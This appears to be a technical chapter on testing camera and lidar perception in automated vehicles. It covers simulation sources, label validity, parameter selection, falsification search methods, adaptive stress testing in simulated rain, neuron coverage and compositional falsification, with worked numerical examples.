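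The main weakness of game engines is their limited stock of objects. Fremont, Yue and colleagues had 13 car models, and could change their colours but not their shapes. A network that recognises all 13 in every kind of light may still fail on a different model. Rendered surfaces can also look too clean or regular, which can make an image harder or easier for the network than a photograph of the same scene. The size of this effect depends on the network and has to be measured by comparison with images from real cameras.

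Physics-based models calculate what a particular sensor would record. For a camera, they can add the lens blur, exposure and electronic noise that images designed for video game players leave out. For lidar, they calculate how much of each laser pulse returns. In clear air, the energy returning from a surface larger than the beam falls with the square of the distance, so a coat at 60 metres returns a quarter of the energy it does at 30 metres. Fog weakens the pulse in both directions. If too little energy returns for the sensor to detect, the model deletes the point.

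In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving tests. They found 28 that model sensor physics, half of them for lidar alone. Researchers calibrate or validate these models against real measurements, and the models are least reliable for materials that nobody measured, such as a wet black coat. Even an accurate sensor model can't make up for objects missing from the simulated street, such as a bicycle.

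Engineers can alter real photographs instead of rendering artificial streets. Corruption benchmarks standardize these changes so that researchers can compare networks. The best known, ImageNet-C, dates from 2019 and applies 15 types of change, including fog, snow, motion blur and pixelation, at five strengths each. The changes take little computation, and the original labels still apply. However, a network's average result over all the changes is a poor measure of safety, because it gives pixelation as much weight as fog.

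Fog is hard to add convincingly to an ordinary photograph because realistic fog requires a distance for every pixel, which the photograph does not contain. In a common model of real fog, the colour of a pixel is J·e^(−βd) + A·(1 − e^(−βd)), where J is the colour in clear air, A the colour of the fog, d the distance to the object and β the density of the fog. When visibility is about 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre. Fog of this density reduces a pedestrian's contrast with the background to 41 per cent of its clear-air value at 30 metres and to 17 per cent at 60 metres. A filter that adds the same haze to the whole picture can match only one of these distances.

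Inserted objects cause similar problems. A pasted pedestrian may cast no shadow or be lit from the wrong side, and the network may respond to the visible edge of the insertion instead of the person. Altered photographs are mostly limited to open-loop tests, because the camera's path is fixed. If the car brakes earlier than it did during the recording, no photograph exists from its new position.

Neural reconstruction builds a three-dimensional model from a recorded drive. In a neural radiance field, a network takes a point in space and a viewing direction, and outputs a colour and a density. Software combines these values along each pixel's line of sight, and engineers adjust the network until the rendered images match the recorded photographs. Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a very large number of soft, coloured ellipsoids, which a graphics processor can project onto an image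 much faster than it can render one from the network. With either method, the software can render the street from positions the camera never occupied.

These positions have to be close to the original route. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) reports that Gaussian splatting breaks down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, because no camera observed the missing surfaces. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, makes this point to promote its own alternative, but the limitation follows from how the method works. A basic reconstruction also keeps the sunlight and shadows from the day of the recording, and engineers have to model moving cars and pedestrians separately before changing their paths.

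Generative world models are large networks that learn from video to produce the next images of a scene, and they can fill in what no camera recorded. Waymo built its model on Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, and trained it further to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can control the car's driving actions and the layout of the scene, including roads, traffic signals and other road users. They can change the weather and time of day with written prompts. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant on the road and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the data that Waymo's own sensors would have recorded.

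Waymo's publication consists mostly of such examples. It contains no measured errors for the lidar data and no check of whether road users appear where the engineers placed them. Such a check would be hardest for the rare scenes that make the model attractive, because few or no real recordings of them exist to compare against. Waymo also acknowledges that quality is harder to keep stable in longer simulations, and has built a more efficient version of the model for long scenes.

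Other developers have published similar systems this year. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) connects its model to a driving policy and a traffic simulator, and must generate each piece of video within a time limit so that closed-loop tests can run. *HelloWorld* (2026) generates seven camera views of the same scene, which must be consistent with one another. It argues that a practical simulator needs broad coverage and ways to change the simulated world deliberately, as well as visual fidelity.

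The usual image-quality scores do not measure whether each image matches the request that produced it. *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026), a system that combines reconstruction with generated scenes such as tigers on the road, reports a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 7.04 on a public driving dataset. FID compares the average and spread of certain image features in a set of generated images with those in a set of real ones, and lower is better. If the generated images were shuffled among the requests, the FID would not change, because the set of images would be the same, but nearly every label would be wrong.

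### Does the image still match its label?

A test on an altered or generated image is meaningful only if the image still shows what its label describes. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) distinguishes validity from label preservation. An image is valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it some label from the permitted list, and it preserves its label if the original label is still correct. A fog filter that completely hides a pedestrian leaves a valid picture of an empty street, but the label "pedestrian" is now false. Realism is separate from both requirements, since a crudely drawn dog can still be recognisable as a dog.

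Riccio and Tonella examined five test generators on three image-classification tasks, with 220 human assessors. Automated checks accepted 84 per cent of the generated images as valid, but the images did not always keep their expected labels. The checks use a network that compresses and reconstructs images, and they reject images with a large reconstruction error because the network reconstructs unfamiliar images badly. Their results matched human judgement 78 per cent of the time and were less reliable for images with a lot of detail. They were also less reliable for some simple images that looked unlike the original collection, even though people could recognise them. This is a serious drawback in testing driving systems, where testers often look for unusual scenes.

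As with hand-labelled images, a small share of wrong labels can account for most of the apparent failures. Suppose an engineer edits 10,000 pictures of pedestrians to add snow, and the edit erases the pedestrian in 200 of them. If the network misses the pedestrian in 1 per cent of the remaining 9,800, it makes 98 real errors. The test also counts the 200 empty pictures as misses, although the network correctly detects nobody in them. About two-thirds of the 298 apparent failures are therefore faults in the images. To separate the two, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) has several people judge each generated image independently, and separately counts the failures on images that are both valid and correctly labelled.

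People also need to check some of the tests that the network passes. If an edit erases a pedestrian and the network reports her anyway, perhaps because it mistakes a snow-covered bush for a person, the test records a correct detection. For blur, noise and similar changes, engineers can reduce this checking by applying the human tolerance limits that Hu and colleagues measured. Generated scenes are harder to check, because the pedestrian may stand at 35 metres instead of the requested 30. A person would probably not notice the difference, but five metres can determine whether the car stops in time.

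Game engines largely avoid this problem because they generate the label and the image from the same stored scene. But they can still label a pedestrian whom nobody could see in the image, so testers still have to define "visible".

### Choosing the parameters

The description of the operational design domain is the natural starting point for choosing test parameters. For the braking system designed for city streets in daylight at up to 60 km/h, the speed limit gives a parameter from 0 to 60 km/h, "daylight" a range for the height of the sun, and "city streets" a list of road types. The scenario adds the pedestrian's distance, walking speed and clothing. Fremont, Kim and colleagues suggest writing the whole domain as one very general Scenic program and searching it for failures.

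An ODD description rarely mentions everything that affects an image. "Daylight" includes both a high sun behind the camera and a low sun shining straight into the lens, so engineers also need a parameter for the sun's direction. They can find other parameters by reviewing the sensor's known problems, such as dirt on the lens and reflections from a wet road. Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) offer a more systematic approach in *SeFaR*. Their tool takes images and a requirement they satisfy, written in ordinary language. It explores variations through a hierarchy of concepts, which users can extend, and is meant to make only changes that leave the requirement satisfied.

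Testers often choose which parameters to vary informally. In *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with SCENIC and VERIFAI*, Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021) turned ten traffic situations from a US government report into Scenic programs to test Baidu's Apollo. They chose the parameters by observing which ones seemed to produce interesting and diverse simulations. To measure coverage, they calculated the greatest distance from any point in the parameter space to the nearest tested point. A small value means that the tests leave no large gaps in that space. But the calculation included only some of the continuous parameters that they varied, and no such measure can include parameters that the testers have not identified.

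Descriptions based on relations between road users also leave things out. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) represents a traffic scene as a network of links between vehicles. By default, the framework links vehicles travelling in opposite directions only up to 100 metres ahead and 10 metres behind. These limits suit city traffic, but the developers expect users to change them for motorways.

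Sometimes varying a listed parameter reveals a hazard that nobody anticipated. Seshia and colleagues describe tests of TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to keep an aircraft on the centreline while taxiing. The parameters included the time of day (from 6:00 to 18:00), clouds, rain and the aircraft's position. Performance varied with the time of day, and further tests showed that the aircraft's own shadow was the cause. The shadow was not a parameter, so the tests found the problem only because the simulator drew shadows that moved with the sun.

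The number of scenes limits how many parameters engineers can add. Suppose they choose eight for the braking system: the car's speed, the pedestrian's distance, her walking speed, the colour of her coat, the height of the sun, its direction, the density of fog and the amount of rain. With ten values each, there are 100 million scenes. Viswanadha and colleagues completed between 51 and 76 simulations in each half hour, or roughly one every 30 seconds. At that rate, one computer would need about 95 years to simulate every scene, and a thousand computers would need five weeks. A ninth parameter with ten values would extend the five weeks to nearly a year.

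Engineers can test far fewer scenes if they only require every pair of values to occur together at least once. Eight parameters with ten values each have 2,800 such pairs, and one scene contains 28 of them, so covering them all takes at least 100 scenes. These scenes will include a failure that depends on fog and a dark coat, but they can miss one that also requires a low sun. Engineers can instead use search algorithms, which use the results of earlier runs to choose the next scenes.

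Neither approach helps with a hazard that the eight parameters don't cover. For example, no parameter describes what the pedestrian is carrying or pushing. If the simulator always shows her empty-handed, the car could pass all 100 million scenes without being tested on a pedestrian pushing a bicycle, as the woman in the Tempe crash was.

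## Searching for conditions in which perception fails

Simulating all 100 million scenes would take far too long, so engineers let a program decide which ones to run. The program repeats four steps:

1. It chooses a value for every parameter, such as the height of the sun and the brightness of the pedestrian's coat.
2. It runs the scene in the simulator with the perception component and records the distances, speeds and detections.
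3. It computes the robustness value of the recording.
4. It stops if the value is negative or the computing budget has run out. Otherwise it uses the scores so far to choose new parameter values.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes this loop as an optimisation problem in which the program looks for the scene with the lowest score. The methods it surveys treat the vehicle as a black box, so an engineer can use them on a supplier's component without seeing its code. Some need only the score of each run, while others also use the state of the simulated scene, such as the positions of other vehicles.

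### A search in two parameters

In the braking example, each image in which the network misses the pedestrian makes the car stop half a metre closer to her. If the network misses her in the first m images, the car stops 11.25 − m/2 metres from her, so the robustness value is 6.25 − m/2 and becomes negative at the 13th miss.

Suppose that m depends on the height of the sun, h, from 0 to 60 degrees, and the brightness of her coat, c, from 0 (black) to 100 (white). The network does worst when the sun is at 5 degrees and the coat has a brightness of 40, about the same as the road behind her:

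m = 15 − |h − 5|/5 − |c − 40|/5, rounded down and never less than 0.

The tester doesn't know this formula and sees only the scores. The car fails in 2.9 per cent of the parameter space, so a program that picks scenes at random needs 34 runs on average to find a failure. A simple guided search first tests the centre of each quarter of the space, then points around the best result at half the spacing.

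| Run | Sun (degrees) | Coat brightness | Missed images | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25 | 10 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 15 | 75 | 6 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 45 | 25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 4 | 45 | 75 | 0 | 6.25 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 9 | 1.75 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 37.5 | 14 | −0.75 |

Run 1 has the lowest score of the first four, so runs 5 and 6 are close to it. Run 6 is a counterexample.

The search finds the failure quickly because the score falls steadily as the conditions approach it. If the simulator reported only "pass" or "fail", the first four runs would have the same result, and the program would have no basis for choosing run 1 over the others. The score is still flat in part of this example. With a high sun and a white coat, the network detects the pedestrian at once, and the score is 6.25 whether the network's confidence is high or only just above its threshold. Engineers can sometimes correct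 this by including the confidence in the score.

Suppose perception also failed at 55 degrees with a coat brightness of 95, because the pedestrian was standing in front of a white van. Run 4 is the nearest test and has the best score, so this search would move away from the second failure.

### Methods for choosing the next scene

Random sampling ignores the scores. It is sensible when failures are common, when the score is flat, or when engineers want to know how results vary across the whole range. However, random points leave gaps and form clusters. Low-discrepancy sequences spread the points more evenly. The Halton sequence, for example, tests a parameter that runs from 0 to 1 at 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on, so the gaps shrink steadily and the points cover the range fairly evenly whenever the tester stops. For discrete parameters, such as the model of a car, engineers can use covering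 arrays, sets of tests that include every combination of values for any two parameters at least once. Tuncali and colleagues combine covering arrays with a search guided by the robustness value, since their scenarios have both discrete and continuous parameters.

Simulated annealing picks a random neighbour of the current scene and decides whether to move to it. It always moves if the neighbour's score is lower. If the score is higher by Δ, it moves with probability e^(−βΔ), where β is a setting that can change during the search. If β is 2 per metre, the search accepts a neighbour whose score is 1 metre higher about 14 per cent of the time. Accepting higher scores lets the search leave a local minimum where the score is still above zero.

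The cross-entropy method draws a batch of scenes, keeps those with the lowest scores, and makes similar values more likely in the next batch. If it kept the two lowest-scoring of the first four runs in the table, it would favour a low sun, because both have the sun at 15 degrees, but would still try both dark and light coats. The method suits simulations fast enough for hundreds of runs. A common version adjusts each parameter separately, so it works poorly when failures depend on combinations of parameters. If the car fails with a dark coat at dusk and a white coat at noon, this version will also use runs on dark coats at noon.

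Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to all the runs so far. The model predicts a score for every untested scene and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The next run tests a scene where the predicted score is low or the uncertainty is high. This method takes more computation between runs, so it is most useful when each simulation takes minutes and there are only a few parameters. It can also allow for simulators that give different results for the same scene.

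Evolutionary search maintains a population of scenes. It creates new ones by combining the parameters of two existing scenes, such as the car's speed from one and the pedestrian's distance from the other, and then changing some values slightly at random. It keeps the best-scoring scenes for the next round. The method needs many runs, but it works well with several scores at once, such as the smallest distance to the pedestrian and the car's speed at that moment.

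All these methods become less practical when conditions change during a scene. A lidar that scans 20 times a second produces 400 scans in 20 seconds. If the program can choose between two amounts of rain for each scan, there are 2 to the power 400 possible sequences. Path-planning methods reduce the work by saving intermediate states of the simulation and branching from them, but many simulators cannot restart from a saved state. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which disturbance to apply in each situation instead of choosing the whole sequence in advance.

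### VerifAI

*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presents a toolkit that runs the whole testing loop. The user supplies a simulator, the vehicle's software, a requirement and a description of the possible scenes, which can be a Scenic program. VerifAI then chooses scenes using one of several methods, including Halton sampling, cross-entropy and Bayesian optimisation. It stores the counterexamples in an error table with a column for each parameter, so that engineers can look for values that the failures share.

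In one simulation, a test car had to change lanes to avoid traffic cones and a disabled car behind them. A neural network estimated the distance to the cones, and the car was supposed to begin changing lanes 15 metres from them. VerifAI varied the positions and headings of the objects, the colour of the disabled car, and the speed and reaction time of the test car. It found a scene in which the disabled car was orange and the network failed to detect the orange cones in front of it. The test car changed lanes too late and crashed. An engineer might not have thought to test an orange car, but the search could find this failure because colour was one of the parameters.

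The same loop works for other robots. For a robot arm that picks up cups, the parameters could be the lighting and the cup's position, and the score could be the gripper's remaining margin for error. Dreossi and colleagues tested a simulated cart that balances a pole, varying the cart's starting position and angle and the pole's mass and length. A neural network trained for 100,000 attempts still failed in 38 of 1,000 tests. The cart has no camera, so this result concerns only control. The tests of Boeing's TaxiNet, in which the aircraft's shadow caused the network to make errors, are a better example of a camera-based failure outside road traffic.

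Simulation takes up most of the time in this loop. In *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VERIFAI*, Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021) therefore ran five simulations at once. They tested seven traffic scenarios in CARLA for 30 minutes each and completed 2.7 to 5.0 times as many simulations as with one process, or 3.9 times on average. The gain varied partly because some scenarios end early when certain conditions are met.

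They also added a search method that balances testing near known failures against testing elsewhere. It divides each parameter's range into buckets and gives each bucket the value

Q = μ + √(2 ln(t) / T),

where μ is the share of tests in the bucket that failed, T is the number of tests in the bucket, and t is the number of tests overall. The next test uses the bucket with the highest Q. After 100 tests, a bucket with 10 failures in 25 tests has a Q of 0.40 + 0.61 = 1.01. A bucket with no failures in 4 tests has a Q of 1.52, so the program tests that one next. This method, called a multi-armed bandit, found slightly fewer counterexamples than cross-entropy and more than Halton sampling, and its tests were more varied than those of cross-entropy.

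Another experiment shows how the wording of a requirement can give very different scenes the same score. Five other vehicles drove towards an intersection, and the test car had to stay 5 metres from each. When Viswanadha and colleagues kept five separate scores with an order of priority, the parallel search found scenes in which the car came too close to all five. When they used a single requirement that was violated only if the car came too close to all five, cross-entropy found no counterexample. This is probably because the single requirement joins the five conditions with *or*, so its robustness value is the largest of the five. A scene in which the car nearly hits four vehicles but stays 40 metres from the fifth therefore scores the same as one in which it stays 40 metres from them all.

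The bandit method did less well when Viswanadha and colleagues used it to test Baidu's Apollo. The table compares two of the ten scenarios. "Largest gap" is their coverage measure, the greatest distance from any point in the search space to the nearest test.

| Scenario | Method | Runs | Runs closer than 5 metres | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car enters Apollo's lane | Halton | 76 | 30 | 0.9 |
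| | Bandit | 53 | 47 | 50.0 |
| Pedestrian crosses during a left turn | Halton | 60 | 5 | 8.1 |
| | Bandit | 58 | 0 | 31.1 |

In the first scenario, the bandit found more violations but left a very large part of the space untested. In the second, it also left large gaps and found no violations, though chance could explain the difference of five. Viswanadha and colleagues suspect that the bandit needs more runs than 30 minutes allowed. With about 60 runs, an evenly spread search is the safer choice unless engineers already have evidence that failures cluster in one region.

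### Adaptive stress testing in simulated rain

A search for the lowest score alone tends to produce extreme scenes, such as a pedestrian who sprints into the road in thick fog at sunset. Corso and colleagues describe ways to discourage this, for example by penalising improbable conditions or drivers who break traffic laws. Adaptive stress testing goes further and searches for the most probable failure.

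One method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to choose actions that earn a high total reward. Each action is a disturbance, such as a change in the rain, and its reward is the logarithm of its probability. The program receives a large penalty if the scene ends without a failure. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most probable sequence that ends in a failure has the highest total. For example, two independent disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each have a joint probability of 0.01. One disturbance with a probability of 0.05, followed by an ordinary moment with a probability of 0.9, has a joint probability of 0.045, so it would earn a higher total if both sequences ended in a failure.

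Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used the method to make a simulated car collide at a crosswalk. They compared two ways of choosing disturbances. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible sequences and explores the most promising branches further, whereas deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. Deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur, and it needed fewer simulations.

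Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, applied adaptive stress testing to perception. They took 123 recorded street scenes from the public nuScenes dataset, each 20 seconds long and in clear weather, and added simulated rain to the lidar data. The rain removed some points, shifted others and created false reflections from drops. The system under test had a neural network that detects vehicles, a tracker that links the detections, and a second network that predicts where each vehicle will go. It failed if it lost track of a vehicle, placed it more than 2 metres from its true position, or got its final position wrong by more than 15 metres in all five of its most confident predictions. Delecki and colleagues ignored failures that also occurred without rain.

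Tree search and random search tried up to 2,000 rain sequences for each scene. The table gives the share of scenes in which each method found a failure.

| Method | Heavy rain (20 to 40 mm an hour) | Lighter rain (5 to 15 mm an hour) | Lighter rain, prediction failures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 51.2% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| Random search | 25.1% | 22.1% | 21.9% |

Tree search has a clear advantage over random search in heavy rain and a smaller one in lighter rain. The advantage is somewhat overstated, because tree search ran for 90 minutes per scene and random search for 60. With equal time, random search could have tried 50 per cent more sequences. The figure of 51.2 per cent is the share of heavy-rain scenes in which at least one sequence caused a failure, so it does not estimate how often the system fails in heavy rain.

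Delecki and colleagues also tested an attack that removes the lidar points that matter most to the detection network. It caused failures in 69.1 per cent of scenes but took 200 minutes per scene. On average, it removed 8.1 per cent of the points on the affected vehicle, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for tree search. Rain is unlikely to remove exactly the points a network relies on, so the higher failure rate is less relevant to driving in bad weather.

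A smaller experiment shows the benefit of considering the whole sequence. Delecki and colleagues assumed that each lidar point on one turning vehicle had a 10 per cent chance of disappearing, so each point was nine times less likely to disappear than to stay. The attack removed 112 points over the sequence, and the network never detected the vehicle. Adaptive stress testing removed only 15 points, all from one scan. The network then reported that the vehicle was facing almost the opposite way, and the system predicted that it would drive in the wrong direction. All these tests used recorded drives, so they cannot show whether a car would have crashed.

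Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, found that adaptive stress testing repeatedly produces the same types of failure and often produces collisions that no car could avoid. A hundred counterexamples may therefore reveal only one fault in the software, or none. They reduced the problem by adding knowledge about driving to the reward, which led the search to a wider range of failures.

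### Neuron coverage

Engineers can't judge from the number of failures whether they have tested enough. Programmers have long used code coverage, the share of a program's lines that their tests execute, to check for untested parts. Code coverage doesn't work for neural networks, because almost any image makes the computer execute every line. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron, one of the small computing units in a network, counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold for at least one test image. For most of the networks they examined, a single random input covered all the code but less than 10 per cent of the neurons.

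DeepXplore changes images step by step to activate new neurons and make several networks for the same task disagree. If one network steers left and the others steer right, at least one is probably wrong, so the tester needs no labels. In one case, slightly darkening a picture made a driving network steer right, into a guardrail, instead of left. On average, DeepXplore's images covered 34.4 per cent more neurons than the same number of random ones. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepTest, a similar method for driving networks, which searches for image transformations that increase neuron coverage.

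Researchers soon developed finer measures. One divides the range of outputs each neuron produced during training into sections (1,000, for example) and counts how many the tests reach. Another counts the neurons whose output rises above that range. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that computes six of these measures and applies it to several networks, including TaxiNet.

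Engineers can use such a measure to decide when to stop testing only if higher coverage means the tests are better at finding faults. Early experiments seemed to confirm that it does, because adding deliberately misleading images to a test set raised its coverage. But Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, pointed out that adding any images could have the same effect. Their initial 5,000 ordinary images covered 58.5 per cent of the sections. Adding 5,000 misleading images raised coverage to 63.8 per cent, but adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5 per cent.

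Chen and colleagues then compared test sets of equal size, using nine combinations of a network and a dataset. For each size and each method of generating misleading images, they created 500 test sets with varying proportions of misleading and ordinary images. Neuron coverage was generally at most weakly correlated with the share of images that the network got wrong. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) had already reported a similar result.

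The share of wrong answers is arguably an unfair standard for judging neuron coverage, because a test set with 1,000 copies of one failure would get a perfect score while revealing only one fault. But this doesn't establish that neuron coverage measures the variety of faults any better, and no neuron coverage figure is currently a good reason to stop testing. Surprise coverage, which measures how widely the tests range from familiar to unfamiliar compared with the training data, did better in the same study. One version had at least a moderate correlation with finding errors in more than half of the nine cases. However, its results were unstable and depended on settings that are hard to choose.

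### Learned generators and multiple simulators

Some newer methods replace the search algorithm with a generative model. A diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, learns to turn random noise into realistic examples in small steps. Engineers can train one on sequences of disturbances and their robustness values, then use it to generate new sequences with negative values. It can quickly produce many different candidate failures, which engineers then check in the simulator. Its main limitation is that it learns from earlier runs, so it is unlikely to produce a type of failure that none of those runs came close to.

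Language models can guide a search by using the results of earlier tests to generate the next scenario, for example as a Scenic program. Unlike a search over a fixed parameter list, they can introduce things the list omits, such as a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. But the scenarios reflect what the model learned from text, and there is no reason to expect them to cover the parameter space evenly or to match how often events occur on real roads. It therefore makes sense to use a language model to find new types of scenario and a numerical method to search within each type.

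Multi-fidelity testing saves time by running some scenes in a simpler simulator. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) paired detailed simulators with faster ones that give the vehicle the true positions of obstacles instead of sensor data. They ran 592 scenes in both and trained a classifier to predict whether the two simulators would give the same result. An evolutionary search then used the fast simulator only when the classifier predicted a match with high confidence.

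SimFusion was tested on two driving systems. Autoware Mini was tested in an emergency-braking scenario and a lane-cutting scenario, and FrenetiX, which plans a vehicle's path, was tested on a motorway. With the same search time, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures on average as a search that used only the detailed simulator. It also ran 31 per cent fewer detailed simulations. The time saved does not account for preparing the classifier, which took 7.4 hours of simulation for Autoware.

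A comparison by Sorokin and colleagues suggests that the classifier explains only part of the improvement they attribute to it. SimFusion outperformed random selection between the two simulators by only 17 per cent for Autoware and 22 per cent for FrenetiX. For FrenetiX, SimFusion found an average of 43.8 failures per search, compared with 16.2 for the detailed simulator alone. If the 22 per cent refers to the same count, random selection would have found about 36 failures, so it would account for most of the improvement.

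The number of failures also doesn't show how similar they are. Sorokin and colleagues grouped failures with similar distances, speeds and braking. In the emergency-braking scenario, SimFusion found more types of failure than the detailed simulator alone, with failures in 94 per cent of the groups compared with 60 per cent. But its failures were spread less evenly among the groups, with an evenness score of 43 per cent compared with 80 per cent, and many were near-copies of one another.

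A more basic limitation is that the fast simulator gives the vehicle the true position of every obstacle, so the vehicle can't fail to detect one. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of emergency-braking scenes that had passed in the fast simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20 per cent failed. Engineers can use the fast simulator to find scenes in which the car has little time to brake, but they have to run the perception component on those scenes before counting any as passed.

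### What "no failure found" has to include

To judge whether a search that found no failures is evidence that the component is good, a reader needs to know the requirement, the parameters and their ranges, what stayed fixed, which versions of the simulator and component the testers used, and how the program chose its scenes. For example, if a report on a braking system doesn't mention the color of pedestrians' coats, the reader can't tell whether every pedestrian wore a bright one.

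The number of runs matters only if the runs were valid. In the Apollo tests, the software sometimes failed to request a route, and the car hardly moved. A car that hardly moves can easily meet a requirement to stay 5 metres from others, so Viswanadha and colleagues also required it to travel at least 11 metres. In their scenario with an oncoming car turning left across Apollo's path, neither search method found a violation of any requirement, including the distance requirement, in a total of 119 runs.

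The largest gap between tests indicates what such a search could have missed, because any failure region that contains a ball with a radius larger than the gap must also contain a test. The gap was 0.12 for the Halton runs in that scenario and 1.10 for the bandit runs, so the Halton runs rule out smaller failure regions, provided the simulator gives the same result each time it repeats a scene. This conclusion covers only the parameters in the calculation. The size of the gap also depends on their units, so readers can't compare it between scenarios with different parameters.

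The report should also give the lowest score and the scene that produced it. If the lowest robustness value in the braking example were 0.25, the network would have missed 12 images in that scene, and one more miss would have violated the requirement. A lowest value of 5.25 would mean it never missed more than two. If the score was the same in nearly every run, the search had nothing to guide it, and readers should treat it as random sampling at best.

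The most useful addition is to test whether the search can find faults that engineers have planted. They can change a copy of the component so that it ignores pedestrians under known conditions, such as grey coats and a sun below 10 degrees, then run the same search with the same budget. They should repeat this with different faults and random starting points. If the search finds no faults in the original component, that is some evidence that the component has none of similar size and type when the search found 19 of 20 planted faults, but very little evidence when it found only 3, however many scenes it simulated.

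## Finding which perception errors cause the vehicle to fail

Most perception errors have no effect on how a vehicle drives. In the braking example, the network can miss the pedestrian in 12 images and the car still stops in time. If the network misses a parked car in a side street or misclassifies a lorry as a bus, the car usually drives the same way. A search that scores only the vehicle's motion will therefore use many simulator runs on scenes where the perception component could not have changed the outcome.

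*PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) lists what decides whether a perception error matters: how long it lasts, which way it shifts an object, whether that object is in the vehicle's way, and how the driving software reacts. A bounding box that places the car ahead two metres too close makes the vehicle brake early, and one two metres too far away makes it brake late. Both boxes can overlap the true one equally and so receive the same score.

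### Perfect perception and always-wrong perception

Dreossi and colleagues use two imaginary classifiers to find the situations in which an error could matter. They call their method compositional falsification, because it analyses the classifier and the rest of the vehicle separately before combining the results:

1. Simulate the vehicle from many starting speeds and distances with a classifier that is always right. If a run fails, the camera is not the cause.
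2. Simulate the same starts with a classifier that is wrong about every image. If a run passes, the method assumes that no camera error can make it fail.
3. Keep the starts that pass with the perfect classifier and fail with the always-wrong one. These form the region of uncertainty.
4. Generate images for this region only, and run the real classifier on them to find the ones it gets wrong.
5. Simulate the complete system with those starts and images to see whether the requirement really fails.

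The first two steps need no images at all. They search over a speed and a distance instead of 1,800,000 pixel values.

In the example, a simulated car approaches a stationary one, starting at up to 40 mph (64 km/h) and up to 60 metres away. A radar measures the distance within 30 metres. Beyond that, only the camera can alert the braking system, which then goes into a warning mode. The region of uncertainty therefore contains only cases where the car starts more than 30 metres away. The test requires that the cars never collide, so the robustness value is the smallest distance between them in metres.

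To find misclassified images, Dreossi and colleagues sampled 1,000 of their desert-road pictures and fitted a simple function that predicts the classifier's answer from the car's position and the brightness. For the classifier AlexNet, the function was wrong on 8.7 per cent of 300 randomly chosen test pictures, which is one reason the method needs its last step. It predicted misses in dark pictures with the car near the middle of the road. Simulations of the complete system then gave these results:

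| Starting speed | Starting distance | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 |

The negative distances mean the simulated car passed through the obstacle and kept going. In the last three runs the car stopped in time, so the misclassification was harmless.

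For the run starting at 27 mph and 45 metres, the testers also moved the obstacle sideways in the picture to where the fitted function predicted that AlexNet would recognise it. The value rose from −23.86 to 9.09. Speed and distance had not changed, so this is good evidence that the miss caused the collision in the model. Another classifier, Inception-v3, misclassified a picture in which the car was 4.88 metres away. That error did not affect any run, because the radar covers that distance.

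AlexNet and Inception-v3 are too outdated for use in a new car, but the method treats the classifier as a black box, so it works equally well with a current one.

The collisions also depend on the model's braking logic. The car in our braking example would stop from 25 mph in about 10 metres, so a radar with a range of 30 metres would be enough even if the camera missed an obstacle at 40 metres. The car in this model crashed even though its radar had that range. An engineer might be able to remove the failure by changing the controller without changing the classifier.

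In a second experiment, the car had no radar as a backup. It had to brake for a cow using a small network that classified 95 per cent of its validation images correctly. Most of the misclassified images that Dreossi and colleagues tried in this experiment led to a collision.

### Is always-wrong perception the worst case?

The second step of the method assumes that the always-wrong classifier is the most dangerous case. If some other pattern of errors is more dangerous, the vehicle can pass from a given starting condition with the always-wrong classifier and still fail with the real one, and the search will skip that starting condition. Dreossi and colleagues don't prove the assumption, but it is plausible in their radar example, where a single obstacle is present throughout and the camera can only add a warning.

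It fails when the scene changes. Suppose the road is empty until a pedestrian steps out 30 metres in front of a car travelling at 15 metres per second, and crosses a lane 3.5 metres wide at 1 metre per second. If a component correctly reports the empty road but then misses her, the car continues at full speed and hits her after two seconds, in the middle of the lane. A component that is always wrong reports an obstacle on the empty road, so the car brakes. If the road has been empty for at least 2.5 seconds, the car has stopped by the time she appears. The component then misses her and the car sets off again, but at an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared it covers only 12.25 metres before she has crossed, so it does not hit her.

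Errors that alternate can also do more damage than errors that persist, as the changing classifications did in the Tempe crash.

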